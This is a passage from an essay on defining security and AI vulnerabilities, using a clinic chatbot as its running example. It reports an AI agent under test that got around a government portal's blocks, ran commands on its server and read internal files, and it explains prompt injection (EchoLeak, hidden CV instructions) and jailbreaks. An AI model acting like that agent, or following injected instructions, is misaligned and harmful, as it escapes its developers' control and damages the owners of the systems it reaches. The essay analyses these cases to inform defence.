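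Some engineers would say that the triad was only ever a list of goals. Lundgren and Möller reply that many standards and textbooks use it as a definition, and that a property some secure systems don't need is not a goal for every system either.

The definition fails if something can be secure without one of the properties, or insecure while it has them all. Lundgren and Möller offer cases of both kinds. Against availability, they cite a safe with a time-lock, which is safer because it will not open for the bank manager at midnight. They also cite the seed vault on Svalbard, which stores seeds in case of a major catastrophe. The seeds would be no less secure if nobody could get at them for a while. Against integrity, they describe an artwork like fridge-magnet poetry, whose words any visitor can rearrange. Since the artist wants the words to change, it is hard to see what is insecure about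 it.

It is harder to show that security doesn't require confidentiality, because a system with no secrets is automatically confidential. Lundgren and Möller imagine someone who should have clearance, and soon will, receiving a document early to save time. They compare this with a scandal at the Swedish Transport Agency, where outsourcing gave foreign staff without security clearance access to classified information. Lundgren and Möller argue that if those staff would have passed the vetting, it is odd to call the information insecure only because nobody had vetted them yet.

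This last example is the least convincing, because an agency that doesn't vet people cannot tell the trustworthy ones from the spies, so its information was at risk even if no spy happened to apply. A defender of the triad can also reply that nobody is authorised to open the time-locked safe before morning, so no authorised person is ever refused. The artwork also fits the triad if integrity means that nobody changes the content without authority. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) defines integrity roughly this way, as preventing "improper or unauthorized change". But these replies all depend on the words "authorised" and "improper", and someone still has to explain who should be authorised.

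Lundgren and Möller's other cases are about people who are authorised. Edward Snowden leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). To avoid disputes about how he got them, Lundgren and Möller imagine that the NSA had authorised him to read every document he collected. Under the triad, nothing is wrong until an outsider receives the documents. Suppose he has a traffic accident on the way to the handover, and the authorities recover everything unread. The documents stayed confidential, but it would be strange for the NSA to say there had been no security breach. In another version, he hands over the documents, but the recipient dies in a police raid before doing anything with them. Confidentiality has failed, yet the NSA is no worse off than after the accident. Lundgren and Möller conclude that the triad confuses a breach with the harm that a breach often leads to.

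Lundgren and Möller make the same point with a hostage-taker. One administrator controls an organisation's entire system, and a criminal seizes the administrator's children. Until the administrator obeys an order, the information is as confidential, accurate and available as before. But the system is insecure, because the criminal can already make the administrator do anything to it. One could object that the administrator is part of the system, and that the threat has damaged the system's integrity. They answer that the administrator taking a day of sick leave would then also be a breach.

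### The Appropriate Access definition

The imagined Snowden had permission, but given what the NSA needed, he should not have had it. Lundgren and Möller build their own definition on the relation between what a stakeholder needs and what other people are able to do:

- An object O is secure for a stakeholder H if and only if every agent A, for every part P of O, "has just the appropriate access to P relative to H".

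The object can be information or a whole information system, and an agent can be a person or software. "Just" rules out both too much and too little access, so a system falls short if it lets a thief log in or keeps a patient out. "Appropriate" means suited to the stakeholder's needs. In the NSA's case, the imagined Snowden stopped being an appropriate person to have the documents before the handover. The time-lock is no longer a problem, because the bank needs the safe to stay shut at night.

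Lundgren and Möller define security this way but do not define vulnerability. A natural extension is that a system has a vulnerability for a stakeholder if something about it would let an agent get access that is inappropriate for that stakeholder. The "implicit policy" in the CERT definition would then be whatever access the stakeholder needs, and an explicit policy could be mistaken, as the technician's settings were. On this reading, the organisation in the hostage case had a vulnerability before any crime occurred, because it let one person control everything.

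### Objections to the definition

The most obvious objection is that the definition is empty, because it tells an engineer to give everyone appropriate access without saying what access is appropriate. Lundgren and Möller accept that the definition is abstract but argue that it has to be, since anything more specific will be wrong for some system. They compare it with definitions of moral rightness. "The right act is the kind act" fails whenever justice requires something unkind, while more abstract proposals, such as "the act having the best consequences", have at least kept some supporters.

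In a later paper, Lundgren adds that the Appropriate Access definition is informative because it describes security as a relation between agents, an object and a stakeholder, whereas "x is secure if and only if x is secure" would be empty. To apply the Appropriate Access definition, people first identify the stakeholder's needs and then determine what access each agent should have. Lundgren thinks this makes the definition durable. If quantum computers break an encryption method, the information it protected is no longer secure, but the meaning of "secure" has not changed.

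That seems a good answer to the charge that the definition is empty. Most of what people argue about still depends on what "appropriate" means, so two people could accept the definition and disagree about every real system. The advantage of "appropriate" over "authorised" is that it allows for the possibility that someone authorised something inappropriate.

Engineers may also object that they need the triad because it is familiar and helps them find problems. Lundgren and Möller would let them keep it as a fallible rule of thumb. They point out that the triad doesn't rank its three properties, so engineers already adjust it to the case. An intelligence service may care most about confidentiality, and a website's operator about availability. Their proposal is less radical than it sounds, since the clinic's technician could accept every counterexample and still find most of the chatbot's weaknesses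 by checking the same three properties.

Another response is to add properties to the list. The textbook *Security Science* (2025) mentions a proposal to add non-repudiation, which means that people cannot later deny what they sent, and recommends treating the triad with some skepticism. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* reports a list of eight properties, including accountability and privacy. Lundgren and Möller think additions cannot help, because some secure systems lack properties already on the list. Each new requirement could exclude other secure systems too.

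They make a similar reply to Dhillon and Backhouse, who proposed responsibility, integrity, trust and ethicality as principles for security in organisations. A criminal organisation probably protects its information through fear, revenge and perhaps loyalty. It can do so successfully without being ethical.

### The clinic, the patient and the insurer

The clinic's chatbot affects at least three parties with different needs. The clinic needs to keep outsiders away from its records and check what the chatbot tells people. A patient needs to ask about private matters without the answers spreading. The patient's health insurer needs reliable evidence when it decides whether to pay for a treatment. The table applies the Appropriate Access definition separately to three things the system might allow.

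| What the system allows | For the clinic | For the patient | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's doctored letter makes the chatbot reveal other patients' records | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Every receptionist can read every conversation | Secure | Insecure | Secure |
| Patients can delete their old conversations | Secure | Secure | Insecure |

The letter is a problem for everybody, even the insurer, since a thief with patients' details could file false claims. When everyone's needs coincide like this, people can call a system insecure without saying for whom, which may be why the question seldom comes up.

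The receptionists are a harder case. The clinic lets them read conversations to catch bad advice, and the software does exactly what the clinic intended. But one patient has asked the chatbot about her drinking, and a receptionist lives next door to her. The receptionist has too much access relative to the patient's needs, although nobody has attacked the system. Deleting old conversations would solve the patient's problem but create one for the insurer, which might have wanted to know whether she mentioned a symptom before she bought her policy.

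The definition can also give odd results. Suppose the insurer wants to read all conversations to look for reasons to refuse claims. If that counts as a need, a chatbot that keeps the insurer out is insecure for the insurer because it gives the insurer too little access. Most people would say the chatbot's security is working. Lundgren and Möller accept a similar result in a Cold War example, in which a spy has stolen American secrets to sell to the Soviet Union. From the Soviet perspective, they say, the information would be secure if the Soviets could get it from the spy.

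In ordinary speech, people avoid such results by giving one perspective priority, usually the system owner's. Lundgren and Möller mention in a footnote that someone could argue for a privileged perspective, but they do not pursue the idea. This omission matters for the chatbot, because the clinic owns the software but most of the secrets belong to patients.

A single stakeholder can also have conflicting needs. The clinic's doctors may need every record open in an emergency, while its lawyers need most of them closed. Lundgren and Möller discuss a president who has to receive secret information but cannot be trusted with it, and conclude that such a system is insecure. Applied to the clinic, this could mean that no settings would make the records secure. That may be accurate, but the technician still has to choose settings.

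### Normative and ethical standards

A normative standard is a standard for how something ought to be. Ethical standards, which concern how people ought to treat others, are one kind. Many others are not ethical, such as the rules of spelling and the advice in a chess manual. A chess player who should have moved the bishop has made a mistake but hasn't wronged anyone.

Lundgren and Möller argue that security has to be defined normatively. But in a footnote about who should be authorised, they say that their "should" is not an ethical "ought" and refers to the purposes of the information, system or organisation. Their example of a criminal organisation shows the difference. A kidnapping gang's server is secure for the gang if the only people who can read the messages are the members who should read them for the purpose of kidnapping. If the police get in, the gang's security has failed by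 the gang's own standard, whether or not the police were justified.

Lundgren describes security as a "thick" concept, one that combines description with evaluation, as "cruel" does. Unlike "cruel", it is neutral between stakeholders. Lundgren's example is a terrorist group's plans. It is bad if the plans are secure, but anyone who wants to expose them must first judge, from the terrorists' point of view, whether they are secure.

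Engineers' vocabulary is evaluative in a similar way. CERT/CC describes a vulnerability as an "undesirable" feature that an attacker can exploit, which expresses a preference without saying whose it is. Yet it avoids calling the reporting of flaws "responsible disclosure", a phrase that assigns moral blame, and prefers "coordinated disclosure" on the grounds that what counts as responsible depends on the speaker's values.

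The main evidence on the other side comes from Lundgren and Möller, who claim that an ethical conflict can be part of a breach. Snowden says he reported his concerns about the NSA's surveillance to more than ten officials, none of whom acted. Lundgren and Möller argue that the NSA made a false trade-off, meaning that it gave something up without getting what it expected in return. It gave up the public's privacy and chance to consent in order to keep its programmes secret. But Snowden objected partly to that secrecy, so the decision helped to cause the leak. They infer that the way to remove such a risk is to resolve the ethical conflict.

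The clinic could make a similar mistake. Suppose it secretly records patients' conversations to help detect attackers, and a nurse who thinks this is wrong gives the recordings to a newspaper. The recording would have weakened the security it was meant to improve.

The example shows that moral beliefs can cause breaches, so security staff have good reason to consider them. It doesn't show that the standard for a breach is moral. The NSA could have predicted the leak by knowing what Snowden believed, without deciding whether he was right. An employee with mistaken moral beliefs, or one who wanted money, would have been just as unsuitable. The argument about trade-offs also rests on a guess that Snowden would probably have kept quiet if the NSA had responded to the reports. Organisations with compliant staff may keep shameful secrets for a long time, and for them the trade-off would be real.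 Lundgren and Möller themselves note that some employees are not sensitive to ethical problems.

### When affected people count as stakeholders

A moral standard might enter earlier, when someone decides whose needs to consider. *A Transdisciplinary Approach to Cybersecurity* (2024) borrows an idea from business ethics that goes back to Edward Freeman's work in 1984. The idea was originally that managers should balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the business, financial or otherwise, not only its shareholders. Morgan and Gordijn have applied a version based on care to cybersecurity. A clinic that followed this version would ask whether the chatbot is secure for patients as well as for the clinic.

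Asking the question requires no moral commitment. The kidnapping gang could ask it about its hostages, working out what access to its messages would suit a hostage in order to make sure no hostage gets that access. Lundgren and Möller recommend comparing perspectives in this way, including those of malicious people, to find weaknesses. So listing an affected person as a stakeholder does not by itself introduce a moral standard.

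Ethics can enter when the clinic weighs patients' needs against its own, though even then its reason might be something else, such as fear of a fine or of losing patients. If the clinic restricts the receptionists' access because patients have a claim to privacy, its reason is ethical. But the resulting rule, that only the treating nurse may read a conversation, is an ordinary access rule, and a technician could check whether the chatbot follows it without having any view about privacy.

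This suggests that ethics often helps to choose the standard without being part of the test. One complication is that counting patients as stakeholders can make "security" cover much more than engineers usually mean by it. If the chatbot answers one ethnic group more slowly than others, those patients arguably have less access than is appropriate for them, and the system is insecure for them by Lundgren and Möller's definition. Spring and colleagues accept that machine learning systems often contain biases, but they treat fairness as a different quality from security and leave it out of their analysis. Under the broader definition, an unfair service would be a security failure even without an attacker. That might help a patient get a complaint taken seriously, but it would make the word "security" less useful to someone who needs to know whether to look for an intruder.

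A patient's needs are also harder to identify than a gang's, which follow from what the gang is trying to do. A patient may want the doctor who prescribes her medicines never to learn about her drinking, even though some of those medicines are dangerous with alcohol. To decide what access is appropriate, someone has to decide whether her wish for privacy or her interest in staying well counts as the need. Asking her doesn't avoid that decision, because doing what she says gives her choice priority over her health. In such a case, defining "appropriate" may require a moral judgement before the technician has anything to test.

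## How deliberate manipulation of an AI system leads to harm

Once the technician knows what access each person should have, they need to find out how an attacker could get more. A weakness causes harm only if someone exploits it, the exploit has an effect, such as a wrong label or a leaked file, and that effect leaves a person or organisation worse off. Often, at least one of these steps doesn't happen. When they all do, the person harmed may never have used the AI system.

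### Adversarial examples

A computer stores a photograph as a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Call the list x and the classifier f, so that f(x) is the label the classifier gives the photograph. An attacker looks for a second list, δ, to add to the first. The altered photograph x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the researcher allows. One common measure of size is the biggest change to any single number in the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker can make each pixel up to eight steps lighter or darker, which most people wouldn't notice. Random changes of that size seldom alter the label, so the attacker has to search for one that does.

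Suppose the clinic's rash classifier labels a photograph "harmless", and someone finds a small change that makes it answer "dangerous". This meets the condition, but so would the same change if the rash really was dangerous and the first answer was a mistake, and nobody would call that a successful attack. A small change might also turn a borderline rash into a picture of a different skin condition, in which case the classifier should change its answer. So the condition assumes that f(x) was right and that the right answer is still the same after the change. If h is the judgement of a competent person, this means that h(x + δ) = h(x) = f(x).

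Researchers keep ε small so that this assumption is safe, but ε is only a stand-in for human judgement. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers altered real road signs so that people could still read them but a classifier could not. A sticker can change a few pixels enough to exceed a limit like the one above, yet a driver still sees the same sign. Text raises a similar problem, because a number such as eight can't be added to a word. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, discuss attackers who remove the hidden ownership marks from text and images. The paper's formula replaces ε with the requirement S(x′, x) ≥ τ, where S scores how similar the altered version x′ is to the original x and τ is the lowest acceptable score. For a paraphrased text, the score is an estimate of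 whether a reader would think the meaning had survived.

The human judgement need not be a moral one. For example, doctors can sometimes identify a rash with a biopsy. A filter that removes suicide videos from a social network does involve a moral judgement, because the company had to decide which videos to ban, partly by thinking about who might get hurt. But an engineer who disagreed with the ban could still test whether altered videos got past the filter.

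The harm from a manipulated label depends on what people or machines do with it. At a clinic where software judges the urgency of rashes from photographs, the person most likely to manipulate it is a patient who retouches a photograph to get an earlier appointment. Other patients wait longer if the software books urgent cases automatically, but the trick probably fails if a nurse looks at every rash first. A vandal who alters a road sign puts a self-driving car's passengers at risk, as well as pedestrians who have no connection to the car's maker.

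### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published it in December 2025. Many websites insert what a visitor types into a database command written in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a piece of a command where the site expects a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

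Language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives the clinic's instructions, the patient's question and the uploaded letter as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can train a model to prioritize the clinic's instructions, or mark the letter as data, and both make an attack harder. David C argues that these methods add a distinction the underlying technology lacks, so it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

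Filters that look for suspicious wording have a similar limit, because an attacker can always rephrase. Suppose each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. An attacker who sends 100 messages then has about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better. A high resistance rate on a test is therefore less reassuring than it looks when attackers can easily make many attempts.

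David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, an established term for a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack themselves. On this view, the most useful precautions lie outside the model. One rule, from an online discussion between two programmers, is that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's letter, the clinic's chatbot would lose the power to open records, so the hidden line would have no effect on them. But the rule would also block a genuine specialist's request to book a blood test, unless the clinic had given specialists permission to book and could tell that the letter came from one.

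The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could send the employee an email containing instructions that Microsoft's prompt injection filter did not recognise. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions. Its answer would then contain confidential information in a form that the employee's software passed on to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

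Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence of anyone using the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use, though given Microsoft's statement, apparently only researchers made the attack work.

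Spain's national cybersecurity institute nevertheless lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes an assessment, made three days after the disclosure, that lists the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". These entries are consistent because severity depends on what an attacker could do. Engineers found, rated and repaired EchoLeak without having to identify a victim, which supports the view that vulnerability is a security concept. They did have to assume that organisations wanted to keep their files private, which is a safe assumption about almost any organisation, including a disreputable one.

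If an attacker had used EchoLeak, an employee's innocent question to Copilot would have triggered a leak of the employer's secrets. The files might also have named customers or job applicants who had never heard of Copilot, so an attack through one employee's mailbox could have reached them too. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents when Copilot gathers its material. They add that Microsoft's repairs reportedly let organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, which makes it safer but causes it to miss some relevant information.

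The attacker can also be someone who just wants a better result for themselves. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells a recruiter's language model to approve the application. A better candidate may lose the interview and the employer may hire the wrong person, even though nobody steals any data.

### Jailbreaks

With EchoLeak, the user would have been one of the victims, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. This attacker has permission to talk to the chatbot and only sends it messages, so there is no break-in. The attack succeeds when the model breaks the developer's policy on what to refuse.

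When a visitor coaxes the clinic's chatbot into explaining how to forge a prescription, the visitor exploits a weakness in the model: training has given it only a tendency to refuse, which some ways of asking overcome. The immediate effect is a paragraph of text on the visitor's screen, and nobody has been hurt yet. The chain may end there if the visitor is a curious student, or if any library has the same information. If the visitor forges a prescription and sells the drugs, the harm falls on people who took no part in the conversation: the pharmacist, who may get into trouble, and those who take the drugs.

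Sometimes the person who manipulates an AI system is also the person most likely to be hurt. Someone who is suicidal may talk a chatbot into giving information that its developer trained it to withhold to protect people in that state. This person is the adversary by the usual definitions, because they deliberately made the system misbehave, but they are also vulnerable in the moral sense. A security team that saw them only as an attacker would probably block their account when they need help.

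Tuovinen and Halunen point out that people disagree about whether a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability at all. On one view, anyone can misuse a general-purpose tool, and a developer's safeguards are "just arbitrary constraints" on what it does. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, as there is a good reason not to teach strangers to forge prescriptions. But the objection does reveal a problem with defining vulnerabilities by policy violations. If the developer had never trained the model to refuse, a user could have got the answer just by asking, and there would have been no policy for a jailbreak to violate. Under that definition, the more dangerous model would have fewer vulnerabilities.

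One can avoid this result by appealing to an implicit policy that no chatbot should help forgers, whatever its developer says. That policy couldn't come from the developer's wishes, and its obvious source is concern for third parties. Lundgren and Möller's definition also ends up depending on third parties. An answer about forgery may give appropriate access relative to the visitor's needs but too much relative to the developer's. If the developer doesn't care, only the interests of pharmacists and patients can make the answer a security failure, and they are not usually among the system's stakeholders.

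So ethics plays a larger part in jailbreaks than in EchoLeak. A jailbreak is a technical method, and a tester can measure how often it works. But the rule it breaks usually exists to protect people outside the conversation, except where the developer only wants to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity.

### Whether intent separates security from safety

In all of these cases, somebody means to make the system misbehave, so they are all security matters by the criterion of intent that Lin and colleagues use. Lin and colleagues define AI security as a system's resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about factors such as the system's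 inputs, goals and training data.

Lin and colleagues don't claim that safety and security are independent. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car commits a security breach that can lead to a crash, which is a safety failure. Conversely, attackers can exploit a safety flaw, such as a model being too trusting. A change that makes a model safer in one respect can also give attackers a new way past its defences.

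The distinction is useful for choosing precautions, but it applies more easily to events than to weaknesses. Suppose a specialist writes a letter asking hospital staff to cancel a patient's appointments, meaning those at the hospital. The patient uploads the letter to a clinic's chatbot, which cancels the appointments at the clinic. Nobody intended harm, so this is a safety failure. If a prankster had forged the same letter, it would be a security failure. The weakness is the same in both cases, and asking the patient to confirm every cancellation would address both. Lin and colleagues define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that an adversary "can leverage", which is true of the chatbot's weakness whoever wrote the letter.

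The criterion is harder to apply when something behaves like an attacker but nobody has ordered an attack, as happened to the Australian government in June 2026.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an agent it was testing, a language model with tools that let it act on other computers, to research public spending on medicine. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then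 read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate figures, not individual claims or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

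The agent, which is the AI system here, caused an outcome that its developer hadn't intended and that harmed an institution. By Lin and colleagues' definition, that is a safety failure. The portal was ordinary software with an ordinary weakness, which a criminal could also have exploited. Its operator, the agency Services Australia, set about confirming that the vulnerability was real and began repairs, and neither task required knowing what anyone had intended.

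If a security failure requires an intentional attack, the intrusion into the portal was one only if the agent's behaviour counts as intentional. Lin and colleagues list people and organisations as adversaries, such as hackers, criminals and states. But Lin and colleagues also describe an adversary as one who seeks to cause harm, to disrupt operations or to "achieve unauthorized objectives", and the last of these arguably fits an agent that was trying to get data it had no permission to see. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said that an agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all", since it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of a person or company instead. This point about Australian criminal law doesn't settle whether an agent can pursue goals in a sense that matters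 to someone defending a server.

In Lin and colleagues' example of Alice's message, noise doesn't react to her checksum, but a forger can see it and work around it. The agent resembled the forger in this respect. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal's blocks were telling it "no" and that it "found a way around those blocks". Someone prepared only for accidents, such as a mistyped address, would not have been ready for it. So perhaps defenders should ask whether the source of trouble adapts to their defences, and leave intent aside. This test would classify the Medicare intrusion as a security matter without anyone having to decide whether software has intentions. It would keep most of Lin and colleagues' other results, because noise and gaps in training data don't adapt.

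The test would not replace intent in deciding whether OpenAI wronged anyone, which depends on what its staff intended and what they should have foreseen. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, told Information Age that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, because "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the computer from the internet. If they are right, the intrusion was unintended but foreseeable, and the appropriate charge is negligence, which has no separate place in a two-way division between deliberate attack and unintended harm. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, security executive Loris Degioanni says that people supply an agent's tasks, tools and access, and that every assumption they leave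 unstated gives it room to choose its own method.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a case similar to the Medicare one in July, in which an OpenAI agent under test got into some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That is a reason not to blame OpenAI as one would blame a thief, but Hugging Face would still need to change the exposed credentials.

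Australian policy seems to be moving towards treating the two kinds of event together for some purposes. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make AI companies report both "misaligned behaviour" and "cyber incidents", so a company could report an event without first working out which kind it was. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the review that followed the breach also proposed considering an offence of failing to prevent such harm. Such an offence could make a company answerable for its precautions even if nobody there had wanted an intrusion.

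### How often manipulation has caused harm

EchoLeak was a serious weakness with no known victims. To find out how often attackers cause harm through AI weaknesses, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases in November 2023. Four collect AI incidents. The largest, AIAAIC, had about 1,400 entries, not all of them about AI, and the AI Incident Database had about 650. The other two were a map called Where in the World is AI? and the AI Vulnerability Database. The remaining two databases cover computer security in general: a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and a European repository of cyber incidents.

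A case had to meet four criteria:

- Incident: a reliable source reported a real event, not a hypothetical one.
- Intrusion: someone deliberately exploited a weakness.
- Impact: the event caused demonstrable harm.
- Intelligence: the weakness was in an AI component and not in the ordinary software around it.

Six cases met all four criteria. Another 27 met three fully and the fourth in part. Most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more were possible matches, but the databases gave too little detail to be sure. None of the cases in these three groups came from the two general security databases. The table lists the six full matches.

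| Target | What the intruders did | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its users | Provoked it into inflammatory replies | People who read the hate speech |
| Facebook's filter for COVID-19 disinformation | Made small changes to posts so that the filter missed them | Facebook users who saw the posts |
| The Twitter bot remoteli.io | Took it over by prompt injection | The bot's owner |
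| TikTok's filter | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video | TikTok users who saw it |
| A Chinese local government's tax system | Hijacked a camera to get past facial recognition | Probably the public purse; the intruders made $77 million from false invoices |
| PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models | Replaced a component with a malicious file | Developers who downloaded it |

Some of these cases are weaker than the label "full match" suggests. The recorded harm to remoteli.io's owner was that the bot behaved in ways the owner hadn't intended, which may not have hurt anybody. The PyTorch intruders tampered with a file that other software depended on, and they could have done the same to a program unrelated to AI. The tax case may have had as much to do with the camera as with the facial recognition. Only the Tay, Facebook and TikTok cases clearly fit. In all three, the harm fell on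 people who were just reading or watching. Companies that looked only at their own losses could easily underestimate such cases.

Tuovinen and Halunen suggest four explanations for the low count, and assume all of them played some part. Attackers may seldom exploit AI weaknesses, perhaps because criminals haven't yet found a reliable way to make money from them. Organisations may keep incidents quiet to protect their reputations. Reports may exist in places the search didn't cover, such as security companies' private files. The databases may also contain cases the keywords missed. They add that the results are probably biased, since self-driving cars get a lot of attention from researchers and journalists.

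The databases also differ in what they count. The AI Vulnerability Database, which had fewer than 50 entries, defines a vulnerability as evidence of an AI "failure mode". Its entries include ChatGPT failing to obey a user's rules about which words to use, and a faked video of Ukraine's president, in which the AI arguably worked as its makers wanted. Tuovinen and Halunen are cautious about dismissing odd entries, because whether anyone can exploit a failure depends on where people use the system. But they conclude that searching for AI vulnerabilities without that context is not very fruitful.

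Later events support more than one of their explanations. EchoLeak fits the idea that exploitation was still rare in 2025, since researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before anyone is known to have used it. It would have been a partial match at best under the four criteria, because it caused no demonstrable harm. David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection attacks, but gives no count of victims. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few were protected against it, and he warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

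The Medicare intrusion is relevant to the explanation about silence. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost three months after it happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a legal duty to report. After a separate episode, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Tuovinen and Halunen don't list the possibility that nobody notices. Australian government systems failed to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs.

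The Medicare case does not belong with the six, though. The AI system was the intruder and the weakness was in a conventional web portal, so the case fails the "intelligence" criterion. It meets the "intrusion" criterion only if an agent can exploit a weakness deliberately. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about its models' activities, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their agents gained access to outside systems. Even a complete list of attacks on AI systems would omit most of these events.

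## Whether confident false output is a vulnerability

A list of attacks would also leave out one of the most dangerous faults in the clinic's chatbot, its false claim that two medicines were safe to take together. This hallucination could hurt a patient as badly as a forged letter could, but no attacker is involved, so it is unclear whether the weakness behind it is a vulnerability.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

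In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of a language model's training.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns that recur often, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the collection never mentions a person's birthday, the model still completes a sentence about it with a plausible date, because it has learned what such sentences look like.

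Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are falsehoods picked at random. The model acts as judge, and a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

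The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of test statements that it judges wrongly. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the cutoff appear in the model's output and in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will state false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

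In a simplified setting, the share of hallucinations is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. For example, if a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

Some hallucinations have other causes. In ten separate trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out before answering got it right.

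The theorem covers only models fresh from pretraining. In post-training, developers teach the model to be helpful and accurate, which reduces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think that many remain because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

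### A scoring rule that rewards abstaining

Their remedy is to change the scoring and to state it in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where a wrong answer costs nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for abstaining.

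The ranking of two chatbots can reverse depending on whether a test rewards correct answers or penalizes false ones. Suppose both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The cautious one abstains on the other 30, and the bold one guesses and gets 5 of them right. The bold one ranks higher on correct answers, 75 to 70, but it also gives 25 false answers, while the cautious one gives none.

| Chatbot | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right-or-wrong score | Score at t = 0.75 |
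|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Bold | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 |

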